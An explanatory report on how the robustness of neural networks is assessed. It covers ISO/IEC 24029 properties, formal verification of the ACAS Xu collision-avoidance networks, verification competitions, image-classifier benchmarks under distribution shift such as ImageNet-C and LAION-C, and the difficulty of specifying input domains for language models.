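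Some assumption is always necessary to predict how a network will perform outside its training distribution. Suppose the training distribution never produces an input $x$, and two possible worlds agree on the right answer for every training input but disagree about $x$. The training data are the same in both worlds, so training produces the same network, which gives the same answer to $x$. If there are only two possible answers, the network is right in one world and wrong in the other. Therefore, no training method can guarantee success on $x$ from the data alone, and nobody can deduce from the data alone that the network will fail. Clause 5.2, which calls a network capable of achieving its goal "only if" its inputs are appropriate, is in this respect stronger than the theory behind it. The guarantee provided by test results does not extend outside the training conditions, and only measurement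 can show how much performance the network loses there.

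## Mathematical proofs over a bounded set of inputs

A test result holds for a distribution, whereas a formal proof holds for every input in a set. Its claim has the form

$$\text{for every } x \in D,\quad P(x, f(x)) \text{ holds},$$

where $f$ is the network, $D$ is the set of inputs and $P$ is a condition on the output. For example, $D$ might contain every version of one photograph in which each colour value lies within one step of the original, and $P$ might require the label "car". Unlike the standard's bounded domain, $D$ may be infinite, as long as a finite list of limits describes it.

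An input in $D$ that violates $P$ is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the claim. Most verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, therefore search for a counterexample and prove the claim by showing that none exists. ISO/IEC also allows for an inconclusive result. The verifier may run out of time, or its method may be too coarse to decide.

### The four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2

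Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same while the inputs vary over a domain $D$. A classifier meets this criterion if it makes the same decision for every input in $D$. This criterion makes sense only if the developer already knows that the right answer is the same throughout $D$. The developer can also ask an open-ended question, such as how large $D$ can become before the decision changes.

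Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies. Developers usually state it as a threshold, and it suits networks that estimate a number. For a network that predicts how many hours an engine part will last, $P$ might be that a 5% error in the temperature reading changes the estimate by at most ten hours. (A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when a change is informative. This contradicts the definition and looks like a slip.)

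Relevance concerns how the inputs rank by their influence on the output. A developer might require that the pixels with the most influence on the label "vehicle" lie on the wheels. Experts can disagree about whether a ranking is acceptable, and ISO/IEC suggests settling such cases by a vote, so $P$ depends partly on human judgement here.

Reachability analysis covers many steps instead of one, and checks whether a system controlled by the network can ever enter a given set of states, such as collisions. This requires a model of the environment, because each action changes the next input.

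A stability criterion *shall* define at least the space of input values, the space of output values and the expected property, so "the network is stable" is not a complete claim under the standard. Developers may use a criterion to compare networks only if the networks perform the same task and the criterion is used to prove the same objective on the same domain. For example, if one developer proves stability for changes of one colour step and another proves it for changes of two steps on different photographs, the two proofs cannot be used to rank the networks.

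Robustness properties can also be local or global. A local property starts from one sample. In the standard's example, a network correctly classifies an image as a car, and the property is that it still does so when the image is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees. A proof of this covers only that image and its rotations, so every other photograph needs its own proof. A global property covers all possible inputs. Developers can write one down when each input value has a meaning, such as a distance in feet, but nobody has a list of limits on pixel values that picks out exactly the images of cars.

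### The ACAS Xu networks

Aircraft collision avoidance is the standard's example of a system with meaningful inputs, and much of the verification research uses one such system, ACAS Xu. It is a version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It warns an aircraft (the "ownship") about another aircraft (the "intruder") and advises a horizontal turn. The original design looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. These networks were an early prototype, and results about them do not automatically apply to later versions.

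Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give the inputs and their ranges:

| Input | Unit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder, $\rho$ | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading, $\theta$ | radians | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading, $\psi$ | radians | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| Speed of the ownship, $v_{\text{own}}$ | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
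| Speed of the intruder, $v_{\text{int}}$ | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |
| Time until loss of vertical separation, $\tau$ | seconds | nine values from 0 to 100 |
| Previous advisory | none | five values |

The last two inputs determine which of the 45 networks is used, and the other five go into that network. Each network has 300 ReLUs and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

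Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third covers an intruder directly ahead that is flying towards the ownship, and its $D$ is

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960.$$

The property $P$ is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score, so the network has to advise some turn. The verifier Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours in total. The proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in $D$, which simulation could not do. But $D$ occupies only about one forty-millionth of the full range of the five inputs.

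### How a solver splits cases

A ReLU has two cases. It is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Each case is linear, so once a solver has fixed the case of every ReLU, the whole network is linear. The simplex method, a standard technique for linear inequalities, can then determine whether any input in $D$ that produces those cases violates $P$.

A tiny network adapted from the worked example of Katz and colleagues shows the steps. It has one input and two ReLUs, and it computes

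$$y = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x),$$

which is the absolute value of $x$. Let $D$ be the numbers from $-1$ to $1$, and let $P$ be $y \le 1$. The solver looks for an $x$ in $D$ with $y > 1$.

1. Suppose the first ReLU is active and the second inactive. Then $x \ge 0$ and $y = x$, so a counterexample would need $x > 1$, which is outside $D$.
2. Suppose the first is inactive and the second active. Then $x \le 0$ and $y = -x$, so a counterexample would need $x < -1$, also outside $D$.
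3. Suppose both are active or both inactive. Then $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, which satisfies $P$.

No case contains a counterexample, so the claim is true.

With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for one ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. Reluplex saves time by putting off the splits. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows values that break the ReLU's rule, and corrects them one ReLU at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. It also keeps narrowing the limits on every variable. If a ReLU's input can no longer be negative, that ReLU is active and needs no split. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

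Reluplex proved the first property for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. It also ran out of time on the seventh property, under which a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. For that property, $D$ was the entire range of the five inputs. For the eighth property, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues reported that retraining would address it.

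### Abstract interpretation and answers of "unknown"

Abstract interpretation avoids most of the splitting by giving up exactness. For each layer, the verifier computes a simple shape that encloses every value an input in $D$ could produce there. The simplest shape is an interval for each number in the layer's output.

In the tiny network, $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the interval computed for their sum is 0 to 2. This interval is too wide because it does not reflect that the two ReLUs cannot both output 1 for the same $x$. The network's true output never exceeds 1.

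If $P$ is $y \le 3$, this calculation proves it. If $P$ is $y \le 1$, the calculation cannot prove it, because the interval extends to 2. It does not refute $P$ either, because no input produces an output of 2. The verifier has to return "unknown", even though the claim is true. Splitting $D$ at zero solves the problem here. On each half, one ReLU outputs zero and the sum lies between 0 and 1, which proves $P$.

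Many current verifiers alternate in this way between enclosing the outputs and splitting the difficult cases. They also use tighter shapes, such as zonotopes, which represent how values depend on one another. The enclosure still tends to loosen as a network gets deeper or $D$ gets larger, and splitting more cases takes more time.

### Near-collisions in the closed loop

The ten properties of Katz and colleagues each concern a single output. But ACAS Xu is meant to keep aircraft apart over a minute or more. It issues an advisory every second, and each turn an aircraft makes changes the next input. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop.

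The third property shows how little a proof about one output may contribute to safety over time. It covers two aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. All 42 networks provably advise a turn, but the advice comes too late to make much difference. If they are at the same altitude, the aircraft would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn would move the ownship sideways by less than 25 feet in that time.

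Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop was safe. They generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, the ownship followed every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

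To get a finite number of cases, they rounded the state of the two aircraft before passing it to the network, using steps of 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings. They then divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups and calculated where the aircraft in each group must have been one second earlier. Next they ran the networks on those earlier states to check whether the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the near-collision. If not, that path was impossible. Otherwise they went back another second, and repeated this until no path remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which an encounter begins.

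Rounding changes the system, so a collision in the rounded version might not occur in the original. Bak and Tran replayed the collisions they found on the original networks and used finer steps if the aircraft stayed apart. They usually needed less than a minute to find a near-collision that was real. They published four in detail:

- The ownship flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advised a turn almost as soon as the intruder came within range, but the two still passed within 309 feet of each other. An earlier turn would require a longer range than the one in training.
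- A slow ownship had already left the path of a fast intruder behind it. The network advised a turn that took it back into that path, and the aircraft came within 254 feet. Without the system, there would have been no near-collision.
- The ownship flew at 964 feet per second, and the aircraft were 75 seconds from losing vertical separation. They ended up 498.5 feet apart, just inside the limit.
- The intruder flew at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the near-collision, $\theta$ jumped from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, which are the same direction, and the advice switched from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input was the cause.

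The rounded system has been proven safe for a narrower $D$, in which the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Under the same assumptions, it never has a near-collision in this range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks without rounding, although a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product.

Random testing would easily have missed most of this. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters at the same altitude, about one in 88,000 ended in a near-collision. When the aircraft were climbing or descending relative to each other, about one in 21 million did. In 150 million of those simulations, no near-collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the ownship in the published case was flying at 964. They drew these encounters evenly from the whole operating range, so the rates are not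 estimates for real air traffic.

Proofs about single steps can establish safety over time if each step leads to a state that the proofs also cover. Suppose developers find a set of states that contains no collisions, and prove that the network's next action from any state in the set leads to a state in the same set. A system that starts in the set can then never collide. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties has this form, but other researchers now attempt such proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes problems of this kind for nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables. The proposers put the physics of each task into the network file so that an ordinary verifier can handle it.

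### Exact numbers and rounded ones

These proofs usually treat numbers as exact. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In the usual double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. Two processors that add up a layer's products in different orders can get slightly different outputs from the same network, which may change the answer if two scores are nearly tied.

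The verifier may also round. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 steps, Reluplex measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct answer. Some later tools account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, say it does so on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors. Bak and Tran avoided much of the problem by running the networks instead of reasoning about their layers.

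To allow for rounding, the organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, in earlier years accepted counterexamples that lay very slightly outside $D$. A claim can be true on $D$ and false on a slightly larger set, so they could in principle have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem. In 2026 they required the input to lie exactly within $D$ and ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of violating $P$ by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not count the result against another tool's proof. This makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdicts still depend on the software.

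Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and the proposers of some problems know the answers in advance. Checking verifiers against known answers matters more as the tools become quicker to write. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### How large a network and region verifiers can handle

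In 2025, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 report lists 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all. First place went to α,β-CROWN, which encloses the outputs between linear bounds and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. These are some of the problems that the organisers set, which does not mean that the tools solved all of them:

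| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Input region |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | limits on five physical quantities |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | each of 3,072 colour values may change by 1/255 of the scale |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | from one altered pixel to changes in all 150,528 values |

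The largest network has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the input regions for images are tiny. The MetaRoom rotation is 20,000 times smaller than the 5-degree rotation in the standard's example, although it turns the camera rather than the picture. The proof must cover every combination of pixel values between the lowest and highest that each pixel takes during the movement. That region includes many images that no camera movement would produce, and it grows with the size of the movement.

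The time a proof takes can depend more on the size of the region than on the size of the network. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any of its values altered the network's advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours.

The most informative figures in Ladner and colleagues come from image classifiers that a researcher had trained to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value. It timed out after 1,000 seconds on another 6.6%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2% of the images correctly, and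 α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct for 35.5%. Training for the larger changes had made the network less accurate even on unaltered images.

A wider network at 2/255 had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but a lower proven accuracy, 60.3%. The lower figure does not show that it is less robust, because the verifier timed out on 14.3% of its images. If all the unfinished proofs succeeded, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The comparison therefore remains undecided, even though the task, domain and objective are the same, as the standard requires.

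### The uncertainty that moves to D and P

Suppose a proof is correct and rounding does no harm. If $Q$ is the distribution of field inputs, then

$$Q(P \text{ fails}) \le Q(x \notin D).$$

If a proof shows that a network satisfies a property $P$ on every input in a set $D$, the network can break $P$ only on inputs outside $D$. The probability that it breaks $P$ in use is therefore at most the probability that an input falls outside $D$. This bound is much stronger than a test result in that it requires no training data and no knowledge of how often the inputs inside $D$ occur. But the probability of an input outside $D$ depends on where the network is used, so someone has to measure it there or check each input at run time.

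For a local property, the right-hand side is usually close to 1, because $D$ is a small neighbourhood of one test photograph and a new photograph will almost never fall within it. A proven accuracy of 66% is therefore still a statistic about a sample of test images, with the same limits as ordinary accuracy.

Defining $D$ is harder still when the inputs have no natural limits. For one set of competition problems, researchers took sentences that a chatbot should recognise, such as questions about whether it is human, and generated variants with the same meaning. They converted each variant into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing the results. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But if a user phrases the question in a way that nobody generated, the numbers for that sentence may lie outside the box.

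A proof also does not test clause 5.2, because it shows that membership of $D$ is *sufficient* for $P$, not that it is necessary. The network may work just as well outside $D$.

The choice of $P$ can make a property too strict or too weak. The second property of Katz and colleagues was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the property had been too strict. Every network satisfied the third property, but it was too weak to keep two aircraft apart.

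## Experiments that move image classifiers away from their training data

Verifiers can handle only very small changes to an image, so anyone who wants to know how fog or an odd camera angle affects a classifier has to measure it. Under the performance-drop method of draft Part 3, introduced earlier, a network with performance $A_{\text{in}}$ on in-domain data and $A_{\text{out}}$ under changed conditions counts as robust to the change if

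$$A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{out}} < t.$$

ISO requires assessors to justify the threshold $t$ based on the task, the use case and existing good practice, but does not suggest a value. Assessors must also test each kind of change separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations.

The draft describes three types of dataset for statistical tests. A *common* dataset is a single collection that represents a domain, and assessors usually alter it automatically. *Instance-level contrastive* data consist of pairs that differ only in the condition under test, such as the same street with and without fog. *Set-level contrastive* data consist of two separate collections, such as a thousand clear photographs from one city and three hundred foggy ones from another. Fog should be the main difference, but the collections may also differ in size and source.

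Comparing a photograph with an altered copy of it gives better evidence of cause than comparing two separate collections of photographs. If a network labels a clear photograph correctly and a foggy copy wrongly, the fog is responsible, because nothing else changed. If the clear and foggy photographs came from two different cities, the errors might instead come from a difference in the width of the streets. But separate collections can include changes that no program can imitate well.

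Researchers were measuring such drops in image classifiers years before the draft existed, mostly with networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. They measured how much accuracy a network lost but set no threshold for an acceptable loss.

### A repeat of the original data collection

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, and tried to repeat the original procedure exactly. They took candidate photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Crowd workers then looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given object. The final set had 10,000 images, ten for each class.

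Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test images. The best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could account for about one point of the drop. Researchers had reused the old test images for almost a decade and might have tuned their networks to them. If so, the newest networks, which had the most opportunity for such tuning, should have improved on older networks by less on the new images than on the old ones, but they improved by slightly more.

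The networks' scores depended heavily on which photographs were chosen. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of the workers had selected each image, then built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of candidates. Compared with the original test set, networks scored 11.8 points lower when the average share was 73%, 3.2 points lower when it was 85%, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93%.

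This left a puzzle, because the average share for the original images was 71%, so the 73% set should have been about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the measurement. Only about ten workers had judged each image. The Flickr pool probably contained many photographs that were hard to recognise, and some of these got a high share by luck and entered the new test set. In a simple model of the process, with $n$ workers per image, a fraction

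$$\frac{n}{n+4}$$

of the new set has the intended difficulty, and the rest is as hard as the unfiltered pool. (The 4 depends on the assumed spread of difficulty.) With ten workers, 29% of the set would be too hard in this sense.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the shares with 40 workers per image and got 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

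The networks did therefore perform worse, mostly because the new photographs were harder to recognise. A developer is unlikely to have listed difficulty as an attribute. It is a quantity, so it fits the standard's definition, but measuring it requires asking many people about each photograph. The *set* of possible inputs had not changed, since both test sets contained correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same 1,000 classes. Hard photographs were more frequent in the new test set, but definition 3.1 does not cover how often inputs occur.

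### Fifteen artificial corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered the old test images instead of collecting new ones. Their dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, including random noise, motion blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression, at five severities each. Every altered image can be compared with its original, so this is close to the draft's instance-level data. The comparison is slightly imperfect because they saved the altered images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

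For each corruption, they added up a network's error rates at the five severities and divided the total by AlexNet's. The corruption score below is the average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage. They calculated the drop score the same way, but first subtracted each network's error rate on unaltered images from its error rates on corrupted ones. Lower is better for both scores.

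| Network | Error on unaltered images | Corruption score | Drop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors on corrupted images than AlexNet, but its drop score rated it slightly less robust because it had more accuracy to lose. An assessor who looked only at the drop could therefore prefer AlexNet. The draft's method needs a minimum for $A_{\text{out}}$ as well as the threshold for the difference, at least when it is used to choose between networks.

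Fog, snow and brightness are obvious attributes for a developer to list when the camera is outdoors. JPEG compression and pixelation are easier to forget, because they arise after light has reached the sensor, in software that the network's developer may never have looked at.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested stability, using sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the image's size changed gradually, ResNet-18's prediction changed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. The test doesn't require labels, so a developer could repeat it on images from where the classifier will be used.

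### New viewpoints, backgrounds and places

People usually photograph a chair upright and in a room, so a network can use the room as a shortcut. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, removed such clues by randomizing the background, rotation and viewpoint. Crowd workers took the pictures with a mobile app. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). *ObjectNet* reports a 40 to 45% drop in performance compared with other benchmarks.

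A developer would probably list viewpoint, which also appears in the standard's face example, and perhaps rotation. The developer is less likely to list background, because it isn't a property of the object. But a network may depend on background, and the attributes that the trained network uses also have to stay the same, by the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues.

It is hard to say how much of the loss came from the background, because all three attributes changed together. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reran several networks on the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, after cropping each picture to the object. Accuracy rose by around 20 to 30%, but a large gap to ImageNet remained. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Cropping removes most of the background, but it also makes the object larger in the network's input, so this experiment doesn't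 isolate the background's effect.

WILDS, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, uses real shifts between hospitals, cameras or regions, and many attributes of the data may change with each shift. A developer could easily write "images from hospitals A, B and C" into a specification, and anybody could check it. But hospital D may have different scanners, staff and patients, and the specification doesn't identify which of these differences affect the network's performance. Two hospitals also make poor set-level contrastive data by the draft's rule, since it is hard to ensure that their main difference is the one under test. A drop in accuracy at hospital D is therefore good evidence that the network generalizes poorly, but it doesn't show much about what to repair.

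### Ordinary accuracy as a guide to accuracy under shift

In these experiments, networks that did better on ordinary test images usually did better on changed ones too. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the relation well. For their ImageNet networks, with accuracies in per cent,

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

A developer could have used this to predict that a network with 78.3% accuracy on the old images would get about 66.7% on the new ones. ResNet-152 got 67.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise attribute most of the progress on corrupted images between AlexNet and ResNet to better accuracy on uncorrupted images.

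Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they stress that it may not be the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each network has a skill $s$. If the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s - \text{difficulty})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the network's accuracy on the whole test set is

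$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

A new test set changes $\mu$ and perhaps $\sigma$. If we apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to each network's accuracies on the old and new test sets and plot one against the other, the points lie exactly on a line. If $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu$ rises from 0 to 0.5, accuracy falls from 76% to 64% for a network with skill 1, but only from 92% to 86% for one with skill 2.

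Under the model, an image that is hard for one network is hard for all of them. This is plausible when the new images are the same kind of photograph but slightly less clear, and less plausible when the change affects something that only some networks rely on. In the table above, DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on unaltered images but has the better corruption score. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images but differed on pixelated ones. Accuracy on unaltered images is therefore a reasonable first guess at performance under a mild shift, but it cannot replace testing on the shifted images.

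### The dispute over web-scale training data

Newer networks learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from the web. OpenAI trained one of the best known, CLIP, on images and their captions. Such networks lose much less accuracy on the older benchmarks than networks trained only on ImageNet. They may have learned features that carry over to unfamiliar images, or the benchmark images may no longer be unfamiliar, because the web contains many blurred, foggy and badly compressed photographs.

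In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that the second explanation has to be taken seriously. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. They also cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that test sets with a changed style overlap with the same collection. In the terms of the standard, the training distribution grew until it covered the test, while the intended domain may not have changed.

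Some of the old corruptions still reduce accuracy. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy declined noticeably under one type of random noise from severity 3 and under another from severity 4. Only these two corruptions caused consistent drops in all the networks tested. *SwordBench* left out severity 5, at which the object is often no longer visible and a wrong answer may be due more to the image than to the network.

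Li and colleagues designed six distortions to produce kinds of images that web-trained networks had probably not been trained on. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another redraws it in short, bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with small patches cut from other images. The other three shift strips of the image sideways, scatter geometric shapes over it, or alternate light and dark squares. Using 16 broad classes and five levels of intensity, they produced 131,040 images. They also showed distorted images to 19 students, displaying each image for two and a half seconds.

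| Network or observer | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy (1,000 classes) | LAION-C accuracy (16 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best network | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on web images | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B/32, pretrained on web images | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 54.1% |
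| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not given | 50.2% |
| Best human observer | not given | 55.2% |
| Average human observer | not given | 47.0% |

Random guessing among the 16 classes would score 6.25%. The two accuracy columns can't be compared directly, because choosing among 16 classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000. For one large network pretrained on web images, Li and colleagues also report 99.8% accuracy on undistorted images from the 16 classes. Its accuracy on LAION-C averaged about 57%, nearly 43 points lower.

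Most web-trained networks did far better on *LAION-C* than the older ones, which suggests that their robustness does not come entirely from familiar corruptions. The best networks also beat the best human observer on average. Li and colleagues take these results as real progress with unexpected inputs. But pretraining on web data did not always lead to better results. Two ViT-B networks have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, yet the one pretrained on two billion web images did 10.7 points worse on the test than the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much smaller labelled collection. The two networks also divide images into patches of different sizes, so the training data may not be the cause. To find out whether robustness comes from familiar corruptions or from a better ability to handle unexpected inputs, researchers would have to train the same network twice, with and without the images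 that resemble the test. *LAION-C* does not include that comparison.

In these results, accuracy under one shift only loosely predicted accuracy under another. Among 40 networks that got at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the Kendall rank correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C accuracy was 0.66, where 1 is complete agreement. Ignoring ties, this means that the two benchmarks ranked about one pair of networks in six in opposite orders.

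The label "out of distribution" calls for caution. Li and colleagues justify it partly by noting that networks perform worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. That argument cannot be used to test clause 5.2, because it treats a network's failure on inputs as evidence that they are unfamiliar. Their other evidence does not have this problem, because it compares the images' features, extracted with a CLIP network, with those of LAION. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

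Poor results could also mean that the distortions had destroyed the information in the pictures. Li and colleagues checked this by training the large network further on 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19% to 90%. So enough information had survived, but the original network could not use it. The network would have failed the draft's method, with a threshold of 20 points, before this training and passed it afterward on the same test images. Li and colleagues don't recommend such training as a way to make networks robust, since its benefit may be limited to the distortions used.

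High accuracy on strange images may also depend on cues that other images lack. At the highest level of occlusion, patches cover about 92% of the object, and some networks still name it correctly, apparently from the visible background. Their advantage over people might shrink or disappear if the background were random, as in ObjectNet. People and networks also tended to make mistakes on different images.

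The newest models tested in *LAION-C* date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them, so its scores are a poor guide to how well the best vision models of 2026 perform.

### How often the change occurs

When researchers alter an image and keep everything else the same, they can attribute the change in accuracy to the alteration. This is causal evidence that performance depends on the inputs, but it covers only the alterations they chose. ImageNet-C has 75 combinations of corruption and severity, each with a single corruption. In use, fog may occur together with poor light, and there are 2,625 possible pairs of different ImageNet-C corruptions when each can have any of five severities. The effect of a pair need not equal the sum of the separate effects.

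Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

the accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over corruptions $c$ according to how often each occurs in the world. Their benchmark cannot supply those frequencies, so it gives every corruption the same weight. A camera in a tunnel never meets snow, and one on a mountain may meet it for half the year.

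The same gap separates a drop on LAION-C from a prediction about a product. If a share $p$ of the field inputs were as distorted as those in LAION-C and the rest were clean, the accuracy of the large web-trained network on the 16 classes would be roughly

$$99.8\% - p \times 42.6 \text{ points}.$$

That is 99.4% with one distorted image in a hundred and 78.5% with one in two. Li and colleagues chose their distortions because they almost never occur on the web, so their experiment cannot provide $p$, and a developer has to estimate it from the inputs the deployed network receives.

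## Experiments on language models, whose inputs are hard to bound

A language model is a neural network that continues a text, and the text contains the task. The same network may translate a letter, repair a program or play a game, depending on what the user writes. Unlike the domain of an ImageNet classifier, which has only one task, the domain of a language model therefore has to be specified in terms of tasks as well as inputs.

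### What a specification for text would need

ISO/IEC gives valid English sentences as its example of an unbounded domain. A note to definition 3.1 adds that attributes can still describe each object in such a domain, so a developer can specify a sentence's length and language.

Deployed language models accept a limited number of tokens at a time, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. With a list of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 175,000 per input, there are about $10^{875{,}000}$ inputs of full length. The limit makes the domain bounded under definition 3.3, but it excludes very little. A question in Welsh, a request for tomorrow's share prices and a random string of tokens all fit within it. Formal proof doesn't help much either. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called self-attention to weigh the parts of an input against one another, and ISO/IEC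 names the self-attention layers as the most challenging part to verify.

A sufficient specification would need at least four more attributes: the language, the task, the length of the conversation and the tools available to the model, such as a calculator or a search engine. These attributes interact; for example, a model that reliably adds long columns of numbers with a calculator may not do so without one.

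The task is the hardest of the four. Clause 5.2 recommends a specification that is sufficient for "one or more given tasks". The developer of a face detector knows what those are, but the users of a general-purpose model choose the tasks after its release. Developers of such models usually publish the maximum input length and often some supported languages, but no closed list of tasks. Part of the reason is commercial, since customers want a model that may handle tasks its developer didn't think of. Another reason is the amount of testing required. Fifty languages, 200 tasks, four conversation lengths and five sets of tools make 200,000 combinations, and asking 100 questions for each would take 20 million questions. The developer would still have to judge how well the training data represent each combination, which is difficult when the data cover much of the web.

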